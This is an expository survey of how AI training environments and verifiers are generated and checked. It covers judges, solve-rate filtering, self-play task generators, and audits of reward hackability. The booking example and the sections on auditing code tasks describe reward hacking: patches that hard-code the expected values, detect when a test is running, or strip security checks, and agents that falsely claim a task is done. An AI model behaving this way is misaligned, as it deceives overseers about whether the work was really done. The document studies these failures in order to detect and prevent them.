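A verifier can examine an attempt in three ways. Tests run the files or programs that the agent produced, as in Envs-FORGE. State checks examine the database after the attempt, as in AutoForge. A model judge reads the record of what the agent did and decides whether the agent completed the task.

State checks are quick and give the same result every time, but they only cover what the database records. If someone asks what Cedar costs, a correct answer and a wrong one leave the database in the same state. Comparing the whole state can also wrongly fail an agent that writes a sensible note in different words from the reference solution. A judge can handle both cases, but it may accept an agent's false claim to have made a booking.

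Agent World Model verifies tasks with both code and a language model judge. Code compares the database before and after the attempt, and GPT-5 judges the attempt from this comparison and the agent's actions. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with this combined verifier, with code alone and with the judge alone, and tested them on three benchmarks. The combined verifier was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons.

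Their numbers only partly support their claim that code alone improves on the judge alone. The judge alone did better in six of the nine comparisons, including all three on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real tools. Code alone did better for the two smaller models on BFCLv3 and for the middle one on τ²-bench. It may have done worse in the other comparisons because the generated code often rejects correct work when the environment has a fault.

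Wang and colleagues also had several models judge 100 attempts five times each. Two verdicts from GPT-5.1 on the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time, and two from the open model Qwen3.5 agreed 88.1% of the time. Agreement doesn't mean the verdicts were correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

On the simulated websites, Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge overestimated progress when a page looked right but the database behind it was wrong. Their progress score, which comes from the database, predicted success much better. But it had an advantage, because it consists of intermediate conditions taken from the rule that defines success.

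### How many generated tasks are possible?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often generated tasks can be completed. They had a language model write 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. For each task, a program then searched for a *bounded executable trace*, a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that starts from the initial state and satisfies the task's success condition. Only 48.6% of the tasks had one.

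One of the impossible tasks was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. Each page of the site looked normal on its own, but no working link led to the shopping cart, and the mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the database. The success condition required an order to be marked as placed, and no button could do that.

The next table compares ways of finding and repairing such defects. The rules check for defects such as broken links and invalid database fields. In the single review, GPT-4 looks for every kind of defect at once. The full method combines the rules with four specialised GPT-4 reviewers. When one reviewer finds a problem, the reviewers recheck related parts. The method then repairs the defects in order of importance.

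| Method | Blocking defects per site | Tasks with a trace | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Rules | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| Single review by a model | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

In a separate test on defects that Zhang and colleagues had identified by hand, the rules found only 39% of the defects, but their reports were almost always correct. The single review found 67%, but more of its reports were false, which led to unnecessary repairs.

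The full method uses the search for traces during repair, so its 94.8% figure could be inflated. A separately written search program found traces for 92.9% of tasks in a held-out sample, and the researchers could execute 91.7% of the tasks in a smaller sample by hand. These figures support the result, although the same team did the audit. The reviewers used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

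Zhang and colleagues then trained a small policy to operate websites. The policy has fewer than 10 million parameters and is not a language model. The table shows its success rate on three outside benchmarks after different kinds of training.

| Training | WebArena tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Verified websites, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
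| Verified websites, with added reward for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Verification clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On the WebArena tasks, the first two results are within each other's margin of error. On new synthetic websites, the full method reached a success rate of 58.7%, but only 38.5% without the reviewer that checks whether tasks are possible. Implausible text and prices were the most common defects, but many of them had only a modest effect on learning. Missing buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but did much more damage, because they could make a task impossible, and training then counted unavoidable failures against the policy.

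### Three faulty verifiers for one task

A task can be possible and still have a faulty verifier. In the booking environment, the correct verifier allows exactly one change to the database. Here are three faulty versions:

- The exploitable verifier passes if Cedar is booked on 12 May under "Diaz, Ana", and ignores any other changes. A policy can book every free room without comparing them and still earn the reward.
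- The trivial verifier passes if any room with at least six seats is booked on 12 May. Ben's booking of Dogwood already satisfies this, so every attempt earns the reward.
- The detached verifier passes if there is exactly one new booking on 12 May under "Diaz, Ana", whichever room it is for. A policy might first write "Ana Diaz" and fail, then learn to put the surname first. Its reward rises, but it doesn't learn to choose a room.

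Four short scripts can serve as acceptance checks. Only the first should pass.

| Script | Correct verifier | Exploitable | Trivial | Detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Do nothing | fail | fail | **pass** | fail |
| Book every free room for Ana | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| Book only Birch for Ana | fail | fail | **pass** | **pass** |

The reference solution passes all four verifiers, so this test cannot show which one is good. It shows that at least one sequence of actions earns the reward. It provides no evidence that a verifier rejects every wrong result, as a sound verifier must, because the solution would also pass a verifier that accepts everything.

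Each of the other scripts tests one kind of wrong result, so no single script is enough to judge a verifier. Booking every room exposes the exploitable verifier but not the detached one, and booking only Birch does the reverse. A good set of wrong solutions therefore includes some that each break a different condition in the instruction, one that does nothing, and one that does too much.

A designer could check every outcome in an environment this small. Three free rooms give eight possible combinations of bookings for Ana on 12 May, including no booking, and only one is right. If her name is in the correct form, the exploitable verifier accepts four of these combinations, the trivial verifier accepts all eight, and the detached verifier accepts three. An environment with 35 tools has far too many outcomes to list, so its designers can only test a sample of wrong solutions.

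The instruction can also be incomplete even when the reference solution passes. If the generator left out the word "cheapest", the reference solution would still book Cedar and pass, but an agent that booked Birch would fail despite following the instruction. AutoGym's check for equally defensible answers is meant to catch this fault.

AutoGym's distractors can also supply wrong solutions. In the supplier example, an agent that uses the wrong target of 85% still correctly concludes that the suppliers missed their target, because 81.25% is below both the wrong target and the right one. A verifier that checked only the conclusion would accept this mistake, but AutoGym's verifier also checks the percentage and the target.

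The published acceptance procedure for Envs-FORGE runs the reference solution but does not test whether wrong solutions fail. Zhang and colleagues' search for traces has the same limitation because it stops at the first success. As they describe it, the search examines the starting state first, so it would count the trivial booking task as solvable in zero steps.

AutoForge compares whole states, so it would catch an agent that books extra rooms. However, if a tool sequence only reads data, the final state is the same as the starting state, and an agent that does nothing earns the reward. During training, Cai and colleagues exclude tasks when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, which should remove many of these cases.

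Keeping only tasks whose verifiers accept the reference solution can increase the share of lenient verifiers. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 have sound verifiers, 20 have verifiers that reject the reference solution, and 20 have lenient verifiers that accept some wrong results. The check removes the 20 tasks whose verifiers reject the reference solution, so the share of lenient verifiers rises from 20% to 25%. Repairing those tasks instead of removing them can make this worse if a model loosens the tests to make the reference solution pass.

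A task detached from the skill it is meant to train can also have a perfect verifier. If someone had already booked Ash for 12 May and the search tool listed the cheapest room first, Cedar would be at the top, and an agent could book it without comparing rooms. All four scripts would still give the expected results. Running a script that always books the first room would reveal the problem, as would repeating the task with different starting data. More complicated shortcuts may show up only after training, when the policy is tested on the intended skill.

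### What developers disclose

Developers already use such pipelines for large models. According to Wang and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a pipeline for general-purpose agents to generate thousands of executable environments for its 2025 model DeepSeek-V3.2. They also report that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab used its own environment pipeline to produce examples for imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Neither company released its pipeline or its environments, so outsiders cannot run wrong solutions against the verifiers or count the impossible tasks.

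Some company researchers publish more detail. The paper on AutoForge, also from Tongyi Lab, explains each step, but the system's code and environments were not public, so Wang and colleagues could not compare it directly with their own. Researchers at Amazon AGI report that their system, AutoGym, produced 600 tasks in six fields in under ten hours. A batch of 50 cost $100 to $200, and 86% of the tasks remained after repair. Agent World Model, a joint project of the University of North Carolina and the software company Snowflake, is the most open of the three, with its pipeline and all 1,000 environments public. All three papers describe research experiments, and their figures do not show how often faulty verifiers are used to train commercial models.

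## Selecting tasks by how often the model solves them

A solvable task with a sound verifier may still be too easy or too hard to learn from, so AutoForge leaves out tasks that the policy always or never solves. Other systems use the solve rate to decide which tasks to keep or to train the task generator. They target the *learnable frontier*, the tasks that the solver completes on only some attempts.

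### Why training needs both successes and failures

Many of these systems train the solver with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the policy more likely to act as it did in the two successes. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

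If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). Two attempts at the same task have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance measures how much there is to compare. It can also be written as

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the variance peaks at 1/4 when p is one half, and it falls to zero when p is 0 or 1.

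Reward variance is highest for tasks the policy solves 50% of the time, but these are not necessarily the best tasks to train on. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the variance sets a lower limit on the expected improvement from training on a task, but the actual improvement can be larger. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation also makes its size depend less on the solve rate. In a large group, the average absolute advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the solve rate. This is 1 at a solve rate of 50% and still 0.87 at 25%, so a fairly hard task loses little signal, and the policy has more left to learn from it. Very low solve rates are a bigger problem. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

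### Rewarding the generator for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to write tasks and to solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that fits a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python runs the program to get the correct output, so neither a person nor a model has to supply it. If s is the solve rate, the reward for writing a valid task is

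- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to real software. Their model first puts a bug into a working program and then, with a different prompt, tries to repair it. The reward for the bug is

- −1 if the bug fails a set of consistency checks
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)·s otherwise

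where α is 0.8. The table shows both rewards for a valid task and eight attempts.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The two formulas look different but rank valid tasks in exactly the same order, because the Self-play SWE-RL reward is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward minus 0.8. Both are highest when only one attempt succeeds. However, a task that the solver completes one time in eight on average will produce no success in 34% of groups, and the generator then gets the lowest reward for a valid task. The expected Absolute Zero reward for a task with a true success probability of p is

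(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which peaks when p is about 0.26. A generator trained on either reward with eight attempts should therefore move towards tasks that the solver completes about a quarter of the time.

The model trained by Zhao and colleagues beat earlier models of the same kind, which had learned from human-selected tasks, by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Running the program keeps the answers correct throughout training. It does not show whether a task is worth solving, so the system also shows the generator some of its past tasks and asks for different ones.

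Wei and colleagues needed more elaborate checks because a bug in a real program has more parts. The generator also writes a test script and a patch that weakens the existing tests so they no longer catch the bug. The solver receives the reverse of this patch as its specification, which shows the tests its repair must pass. The system checks that the tests pass on the original program and that enough of them fail once the bug is in place. It also restores each changed file on its own and rejects the bug if no failing test then passes, since changing that file did not contribute to the failures. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files, so a solver gains nothing by rewriting them. It also deletes the program's version history, where the solver might find the correct code.

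After this training, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. With a plain prompt, however, the generator drifted towards superficial one-line changes, from which the model learned little, even though the reward favoured difficult bugs. Wei and colleagues got better bugs by telling the generator to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes. They also turned the solver's failed repairs into new tasks. Training only on bugs from earlier rounds worked less well than continuing to write new ones.

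R-Zero has no program that can compute the answers to the questions it writes. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and keeps questions on which the solver's measured accuracy is intermediate. Suppose the solver attempts a question eight times, answering 12 four times, 15 twice, and two other numbers once each. R-Zero would treat 12 as correct and record a solve rate of 50%. If the correct answer is 15, training rewards the four wrong attempts and discourages the two right ones. The filter makes such errors more likely because it discards questions on which all the answers agree, and the majority answer is usually most reliable on those questions.

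R-Zero also penalises repetition. It groups questions with similar wording and subtracts a penalty from each question's reward, proportional to its group's share of the batch. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, models trained with R-Zero performed best after two rounds and then got worse. Wrong majority answers are a plausible cause, though the experiments do not isolate it.

### What the solve rate cannot distinguish

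Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, count a task as useful if the solver completes it in one, two or three of eight attempts. This band fits the peak at about a quarter, but many tasks that involve no skill also fall into it. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that a task lands in the band is

8p(1 − p)⁷ + 28p²(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵

The table applies this to five kinds of task.

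| Task | Chance that one attempt passes | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The solver has the skill but applies it correctly only a quarter of the time | 25% | 79% |
| Four possible answers, and the solver guesses | 25% | 79% |
| The solver really completes the task half the time | 50% | 36% |
| Impossible, but the verifier wrongly accepts one attempt in 20 | 5% | 34% |
| The solver really completes the task three times in four | 75% | 3% |

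The filter accepts the guessing task more than twice as often as the task that the solver really completes half the time, which it accepts only slightly more often than the impossible task. It would also accept 79% of tasks with a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, or with an exploit that the solver finds in a quarter of its attempts.

Filtering can also increase the share of tasks that the solver passes by guessing. For example, a generator might write 1,000 tasks, of which the solver always completes 600 and never completes 250. The solver completes each of the other 150 a quarter of the time, 100 through skill and 50 by guessing. The filter removes the 850 tasks that the solver always or never completes. It keeps about 79 of the skill tasks and 39 of the guessing tasks, so the share of guessing tasks rises from 5% to 33%.

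More attempts would not fix this, because they only measure the solve rate more precisely, and the solve rate doesn't show why an attempt passed. With 64 attempts and the same band, now 8 to 24 successes, the acceptance rate of the task with a true solve rate of 50% falls from 36% to about 3%. But the rate for guessing tasks rises to about 99%, because their true solve rate is 25%, which is inside the band.

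The problem is worse when the solve rate is used to train a generator than when it is used to filter a fixed set of tasks. A task with four equally likely guesses earns an expected Absolute Zero reward of 0.650, almost exactly the highest possible expected value. If the generator can write such tasks and its validity check allows them, training will encourage it to write more. Meanwhile, the solver's training reinforces lucky attempts that differ from unlucky ones only in the guess.

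### Predicting the solve rate with a probe

Solve rates are also slow to measure. One attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes, and a generator writes thousands of tasks during training. Wolf and colleagues at Vmax and Goodfire AI therefore built PROPEL, which uses predictions instead of solver attempts to train the generator.

The prediction comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model. PROPEL works as follows:

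1. The untrained generator writes a large set of tasks.
2. The solver attempts each one several times, which shows whether the task falls in the band.
3. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and the probe learns to predict from the copy's activations whether the task is in the band.
4. The generator trains with reinforcement learning. An invalid task earns −0.2, and a valid one earns the probe's raw score.
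5. After training, the solver attempts a fresh set of tasks, and only these results count in the evaluation.

The probe reads a frozen copy, so the generator can raise its reward only by changing the text of the task, not by changing its own activations.

The main experiment used code tasks in the Absolute Zero format. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter model, saw five inputs with their outputs and a hint in words, and had to write a function that gave the right output for five hidden inputs. The share of useful tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, it rose from 5.3% to 12.6%.

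Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator with live results from the smaller solver. This generator reached only 14.0% and needed about 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 to prepare the probe. It seems odd that the probe's predictions would work better than the solver's actual results, especially since the probe's balanced accuracy on these tasks was only 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

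Of the untrained generator's tasks, 66.5% were valid, and 15.2% of the valid tasks were useful. Live feedback raised validity to 90.7% but the useful share of valid tasks only to 15.5%, so almost all of its gain came from more valid tasks rather than better difficulty. With the probe, validity was about the same as with live feedback, but 22.0% of the valid tasks were useful.

One likely reason is that the generator also faces groups without contrast. PROPEL compares four generated tasks at a time. If only 10% of tasks are useful, about 65% of these groups contain none, and a yes-or-no signal then gives no guidance on difficulty. The probe's score can still rank four useless tasks by how close they seem to being useful. However, Wolf and colleagues give a single figure for live feedback, without a margin of error, and a longer or better tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

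In mathematics, the useful share of questions with a checked answer also rose, from 24.7% to 41.9% for the smaller solver and from 16.6% to 27.9% for the larger one. The probe also worked without new tuning when a different model, Mistral-7B, wrote the tasks, raising the useful share of code tasks from 5.2% to 9.6%.

The results for software are harder to interpret. A 27-billion-parameter model put bugs into Python projects, and another copy of it made three attempts to repair each one. A bug counted as useful if some attempts succeeded and others failed. On projects not used in training, the useful share doubled from 9.8% to 19.6%. But those shares are 6 of 61 bugs and 29 of 148, from one training run, and the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 on a standard test for two proportions). The larger change was from bugs that were too easy to bugs that were too hard, at least for three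 attempts. The share that the solver always repaired fell from 72.1% to 19.6%, while the share that it never repaired rose from 18.0% to 60.8%.

All these experiments kept the solver fixed and measured how many tasks fell in the band. They did not test whether training on the tasks would improve the solver.

### Three-quarters of the tasks on one topic

The probe also narrowed the range of tasks. Before training, the most common topic made up 32% of the code tasks the generator wrote for the smaller solver. After training, about 74% of them were about sorting and order. The generator had learned to repeat a kind of task that scored well, which is a form of overoptimisation.

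Aiming at one band of difficulty partly explains the narrower range. But some tasks in the band were simpler than their code suggested. One published example sorts a list of numbers, builds a running total and returns the last entry. Since sorting does not change a sum, the result is just the sum of the list, as stated in the hint. The solver completed the task in two of eight attempts, so it counted as useful. The low solve rate might come from the roundabout description, in which case training on the task would teach the solver to interpret that description more than to write harder programs.

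Wolf and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, they trained two probes and rewarded each task by the lower of their scores, so that a task had to satisfy both. In another, they took the second score from an auxiliary probe trained to recognise the first probe's mistakes, which were valid tasks that the first probe rated highly but the solver completed too often or too rarely. A variant targeted tasks from the overused topic. The table gives the results for the smaller solver, with useful tasks measured as a share of everything the generator wrote.

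| Reward for the generator | Useful | Valid | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.1% | 66.5% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 69% |
| First probe, limited by a probe for its mistakes | 15.3% | 84.0% | 32% |
| First probe, limited by a probe for the overused topic | 13.7% | 89.1% | 41% |
| Auxiliary probe alone | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% of valid tasks |

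Two ordinary probes kept most of the gain in useful tasks but barely reduced the concentration on one topic. They reduced it more with the larger solver, where the top topic's share fell from 67% to 54%, but the share of useful tasks also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. Probes for mistakes restored the original variety but lost almost half of the gain in useful tasks. They also require more solver attempts, since only the solver can show that the first probe was wrong. The results for both auxiliary-probe limits come from one training run each, so they are preliminary.

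A third option is to penalize the generator more strongly for moving away from its original version. This also preserved variety but produced fewer useful tasks. With a very weak penalty, the mathematics generator collapsed completely.

The last row of the table shows why validity is not enough. The auxiliary probe had learned what to avoid, so a generator trained on it alone avoided sorting tasks and moved to very easy operations on text. Almost every task was valid, but the solver succeeded on all eight attempts for 88.6% of all generations. The run would have looked successful to anyone who monitored only validity and the absence of sorting tasks.

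### Opponents and judges that also adapt

PROPEL's solver and probe stay fixed while the generator trains. Other designs update several parts together, so that the tasks change as the policy improves. In *Eurekaverse* (2024), an early example in robotics, a language model writes terrain programs to teach a four-legged robot parkour. The programs adapt to the policy's progress, so that the robot learns new skills while practising existing ones. The resulting policy outperformed earlier ones trained on human-designed courses, both in simulation and on a real robot. The method needed a moderate number of samples from the language model to find valuable environments consistently, and it gave the model feedback only as text.

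Training a policy on a sequence of new environments can make it forget how to handle the old ones. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) criticises Eurekaverse for this, because Eurekaverse keeps only the latest policy and trains it further on new terrain. COvolve keeps every environment and every policy. A language model writes both as Python programs, so there is no reinforcement learning. The system records each policy's success rate in each environment in a table, then computes the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment.

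Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time in an old maze and 20% in a new one, while policy B succeeds 30% and 80% of the time. Each policy alone does badly in one maze, but choosing A in five of every twelve episodes and B in the other seven gives a success rate of 55% in both. The environment designer then proposes several new environments and adds the one in which this mixture does worst.

This protects against forgetting but gives the designer a strong incentive to produce impossible environments. A maze with no way out would give the mixture a success rate of zero, which is the best possible result for the designer, whereas the Absolute Zero formula would give the designer no reward for such a maze. COvolve relies on hand-written feasibility checks to exclude these mazes. Sygkounas and colleagues mention regret as an alternative. Regret is the gap between the policy's result and the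 best achievable result, so an impossible maze would score zero. However, estimating the best achievable result requires another strong policy.

J-Zero also covers open-ended writing and advice, which only a judge model can score. It has a task generator, a solver and a judge, and updates all three in turn. The generator's reward for a well-formed task is

max(0, 1 − average judge score − repetition penalty)

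The generator therefore gets a higher reward when the solver does badly. The system then samples a larger pool of tasks and trains the solver on those with the widest spread of judge scores, which serves the same purpose as choosing tasks with an intermediate solve rate. But a wide spread can also mean that the judge scores that task erratically.

A fixed judge may become unable to tell the solver's good answers from its better ones, so J-Zero trains the judge on pairs of answers whose ranking it assumes in advance. It assumes that the solver's answers are better than the generator's, because only the solver is trained to answer questions, and that answers assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks are better than those written in a single attempt.

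Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. It preferred the solver's answer to the generator's in 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. The assumption about assembled answers was mostly wrong in the first round, when the judge preferred them in only 21.1% of comparisons. Dividing up a task does not help a solver that can't yet do the subtasks well. The share preferring the assembled answers passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

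The adapting judge helped despite the bad early labels. After ten rounds, J-Zero scored 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and 20.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 52.7 and 16.4 for a version with a fixed judge. The fixed version kept up for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each method and which checkpoint to report, so the scores are not a fully independent test. The gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family, whose overall score rose only from 30.6 to 31.7.

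*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model as generator, solver and judge. The generator's reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the judge's rating of the question's quality, the question's difficulty (1 minus the average rating of the solver's answers) and a format check. Chen and colleagues include the quality rating because rewarding difficulty alone could lead the generator to write unsolvable or ambiguous questions.

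The average only partly does so. Suppose the judge correctly gives an unsolvable question a quality rating of 0.2 and also rates the solver's answers 0.2. The generator's reward is (0.2 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 0.67, the same as for a clear question rated 0.9 with answers rated 0.9. The system therefore also excludes questions with a quality rating below 0.7 from the solver's training set. Removing this filter reduced the average benchmark score from 59.9 to 56.2, close to the untrained model's 55.3.

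The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve adapts in a weaker sense than the one in J-Zero. Its verdicts can change because it shares parameters with the other two roles, but it is rewarded only for giving a score in the right format, not for accuracy. Switching off the judge's training lowered the average to 57.2, but this does not show that training had made the judge better at recognising good answers. The drop may have occurred because readable scores make the rest of the training more reliable.

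COvolve, J-Zero and Multi-Agent Evolve all reward the generator for the solver's failures, so each needs a separate way to exclude bad tasks. COvolve's feasibility checks are the easiest to inspect, but someone has to write them for each kind of environment. The judges in J-Zero and Multi-Agent Evolve can cover many more kinds of task, but they make mistakes. A judge that adapts can correct some of these mistakes or drift along with the solver. Only an outside comparison, like the one with Opus, can show which is happening.

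### What to check alongside the solve rate

Tasks need a validity check that does not depend on the solver. One of Wolf and colleagues' published code tasks converts a number to binary. The hint says that the function returns a list containing 0 when the input is 0, but the program returns an empty list. The program runs without errors and the task passes the validity check, yet all eight of the solver's attempts failed. A solve rate of zero does not reveal the mismatch, but a tool that compares the hint with the program's output would catch it.

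Some tasks come with evidence that a solution exists. Restoring the original code fixes an inserted bug, so even the 60.8% of bugs that the solver never repaired should be fixable. Generated mathematics questions have no such guarantee. For these, Wolf and colleagues had two other models answer each question twice and kept only the questions on which all four answers agreed. This removes many faulty questions, but probably also some good ones that are hard enough for the models to disagree on. Designers should record how many tasks each check removes at each level of difficulty, because a check may otherwise remove tasks at the edge of the model's ability without anyone noticing.

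A measure of task diversity has to cover subject as well as wording. When PROPEL trained a generator for the larger solver, Self-BLEU, a standard measure of shared phrases, rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, while the share of the most common topic rose from 29% to 67%. R-Zero's repetition penalty relies on a similar comparison of wording and might have missed this too. Tracking the main topics throughout training helps, because a later batch can be much narrower than the first even if the solve rate stays in the band.

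The last step is to examine why attempts succeed and fail. A script that guesses without reading the question gives a baseline, and tasks on which the solver does no better than the script should not count as part of the frontier. Requiring several answers makes guessing harder, since the chance of guessing correctly is one in four for a single four-option question but one in 1,024 for five independent ones. For the remaining tasks, people can read a sample of successful attempts to see whether the solver used the intended skill or found an exploit.

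Failures need the same attention, because some have nothing to do with the task. In the software experiments, more than a quarter of the solver's runs ended without a verdict, for example because they ran out of time or the setup failed. Wolf and colleagues left these runs out of the solve rate and required at least two valid runs per bug. If they had counted timeouts as failures, a bug that the solver repaired in two runs, with a third timing out, would have had a solve rate of two-thirds instead of 100%, which would have put it in the useful band.

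## Auditing and repairing verifiers before training

Acceptance checks run when a task is generated test the verifier only against wrong solutions the designer has thought of, and a solve rate does not show whether the passing solutions are correct. An audit uses a model to search for other wrong solutions before training begins. If the model finds one that passes, the designer can repair the verifier or drop the task before a policy learns to exploit the flaw.

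### Searching for wrong solutions that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied this idea to coding tasks and ran code at each step to check the results. In these tasks, an "issue" describes a problem in a program, and the policy writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests serve as the verifier. The audit has five steps:

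1. An attacking model reads the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which the prompt labels as the fix to avoid. It proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without resolving the issue.
2. The audit runs the patches that the attacker rates as likely to work and keeps those that pass.
3. A script compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution, ignoring spacing and comments, and removes copies.
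4. A second model writes a program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 further inputs. It marks the inputs that the issue describes.
5. This program runs twice on the reference solution and once on each patch. Inputs that give two different results on the reference do not count. If a patch differs from the reference on any other input, the audit counts the patch as an exploit and the task as hackable.

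Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed the tests, and these came from 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was a copy of the reference solution. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the sample, the tests accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference solution.

Some of these patches returned the exact value the test expected, or worked only for the names in the test. One changed its behaviour only when it detected that a particular test was running. Others fixed the tested case but left closely related cases broken. Patches of this last kind are hard to tell apart from honest but incomplete repairs, and a policy could produce them without any tendency to cheat.

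### Why a pass does not prove an exploit

Without the comparison with the reference solution, the audit would have reported 28.6% of tasks as hackable instead of 22.4%. The comparison matters even more when the attacker has not seen the reference. When Rajan repeated the audit with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and left the reference out of the prompt, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) across three runs were the reference solution. The share was only 4% when the attacker could see the reference and avoid it.

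This happens because many repairs are short, and the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. The attacker called one of its supposed exploits a "minimal true fix". It may also have memorised some reference solutions, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

A difference from the reference does not prove that a patch is wrong either, because two correct programs may treat an unusual input differently. Rajan therefore also gives a stricter count of only the tasks where a passing patch differs on an input that the issue describes. The table shows both counts, averaged over three runs for Sonnet 5.5.

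| Attacker | Sees part of the reference | Hackable tasks | Hackable by the stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so an exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the verifier. More attempts also find more exploits. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 35 of the 49 tasks across its three runs with the reference solution, but for at most 29 in any single run. The last row is closest to the conditions of a policy in training, which does not see the reference solution. However, a policy makes far more attempts than this attacker did, so a task may still be exploitable even if the audit finds no exploit.

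Rajan also checked whether published benchmark results could confirm the audit. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, models solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap is limited evidence that the models benefited from weak tests, because most of it reflects how easy a task is to pass. The gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had any passing patch, correct or not. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs, the hackable tasks still stood out slightly from other passable ones (p = 0.014).

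### Wrong fixes in data from generated tasks

The SWE-bench tasks come from real software projects with tests written by people, so these rates do not show how often machine-generated tasks have weak verifiers. More direct evidence comes from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by putting bugs into working programs. Its developers trained a coding model on 5,016 attempts at these tasks and released them. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as a reward. Unlike in the audit, the agent was not instructed to cheat.

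Rajan examined 873 patches, one for each task, whose text differed from the reference. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It considered 91 harmless, for example because they only changed the order or format of the output, and could not decide about 18.

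One wrong fix recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table, and another removed security checks from a login service. Training on such attempts teaches a model to imitate them. But in 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so a disagreement between patch and reference can reveal a fault in the reference or the instruction.

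A second model reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more, which puts the rate of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%. In R2E-Gym's released training attempts, the first reviewer judged 5.4% of 485 patches to be wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from Nvidia, the figure was 2.3% of 384 patches, but the search there was less thorough and the review was stricter.

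These figures come from a single-author study. Every reviewer of the training data was a Claude model, and Claude models also wrote the comparison programs. A person did read the passing patches from the Sonnet 4 audit, and those readings agreed with the executed comparisons. The 49 SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, and the SWE-smith projects were not a random sample. The 6.9% rate excludes patches identical to the reference, so the rate among all training attempts would be slightly lower.

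### Tests that fail on the reference solution

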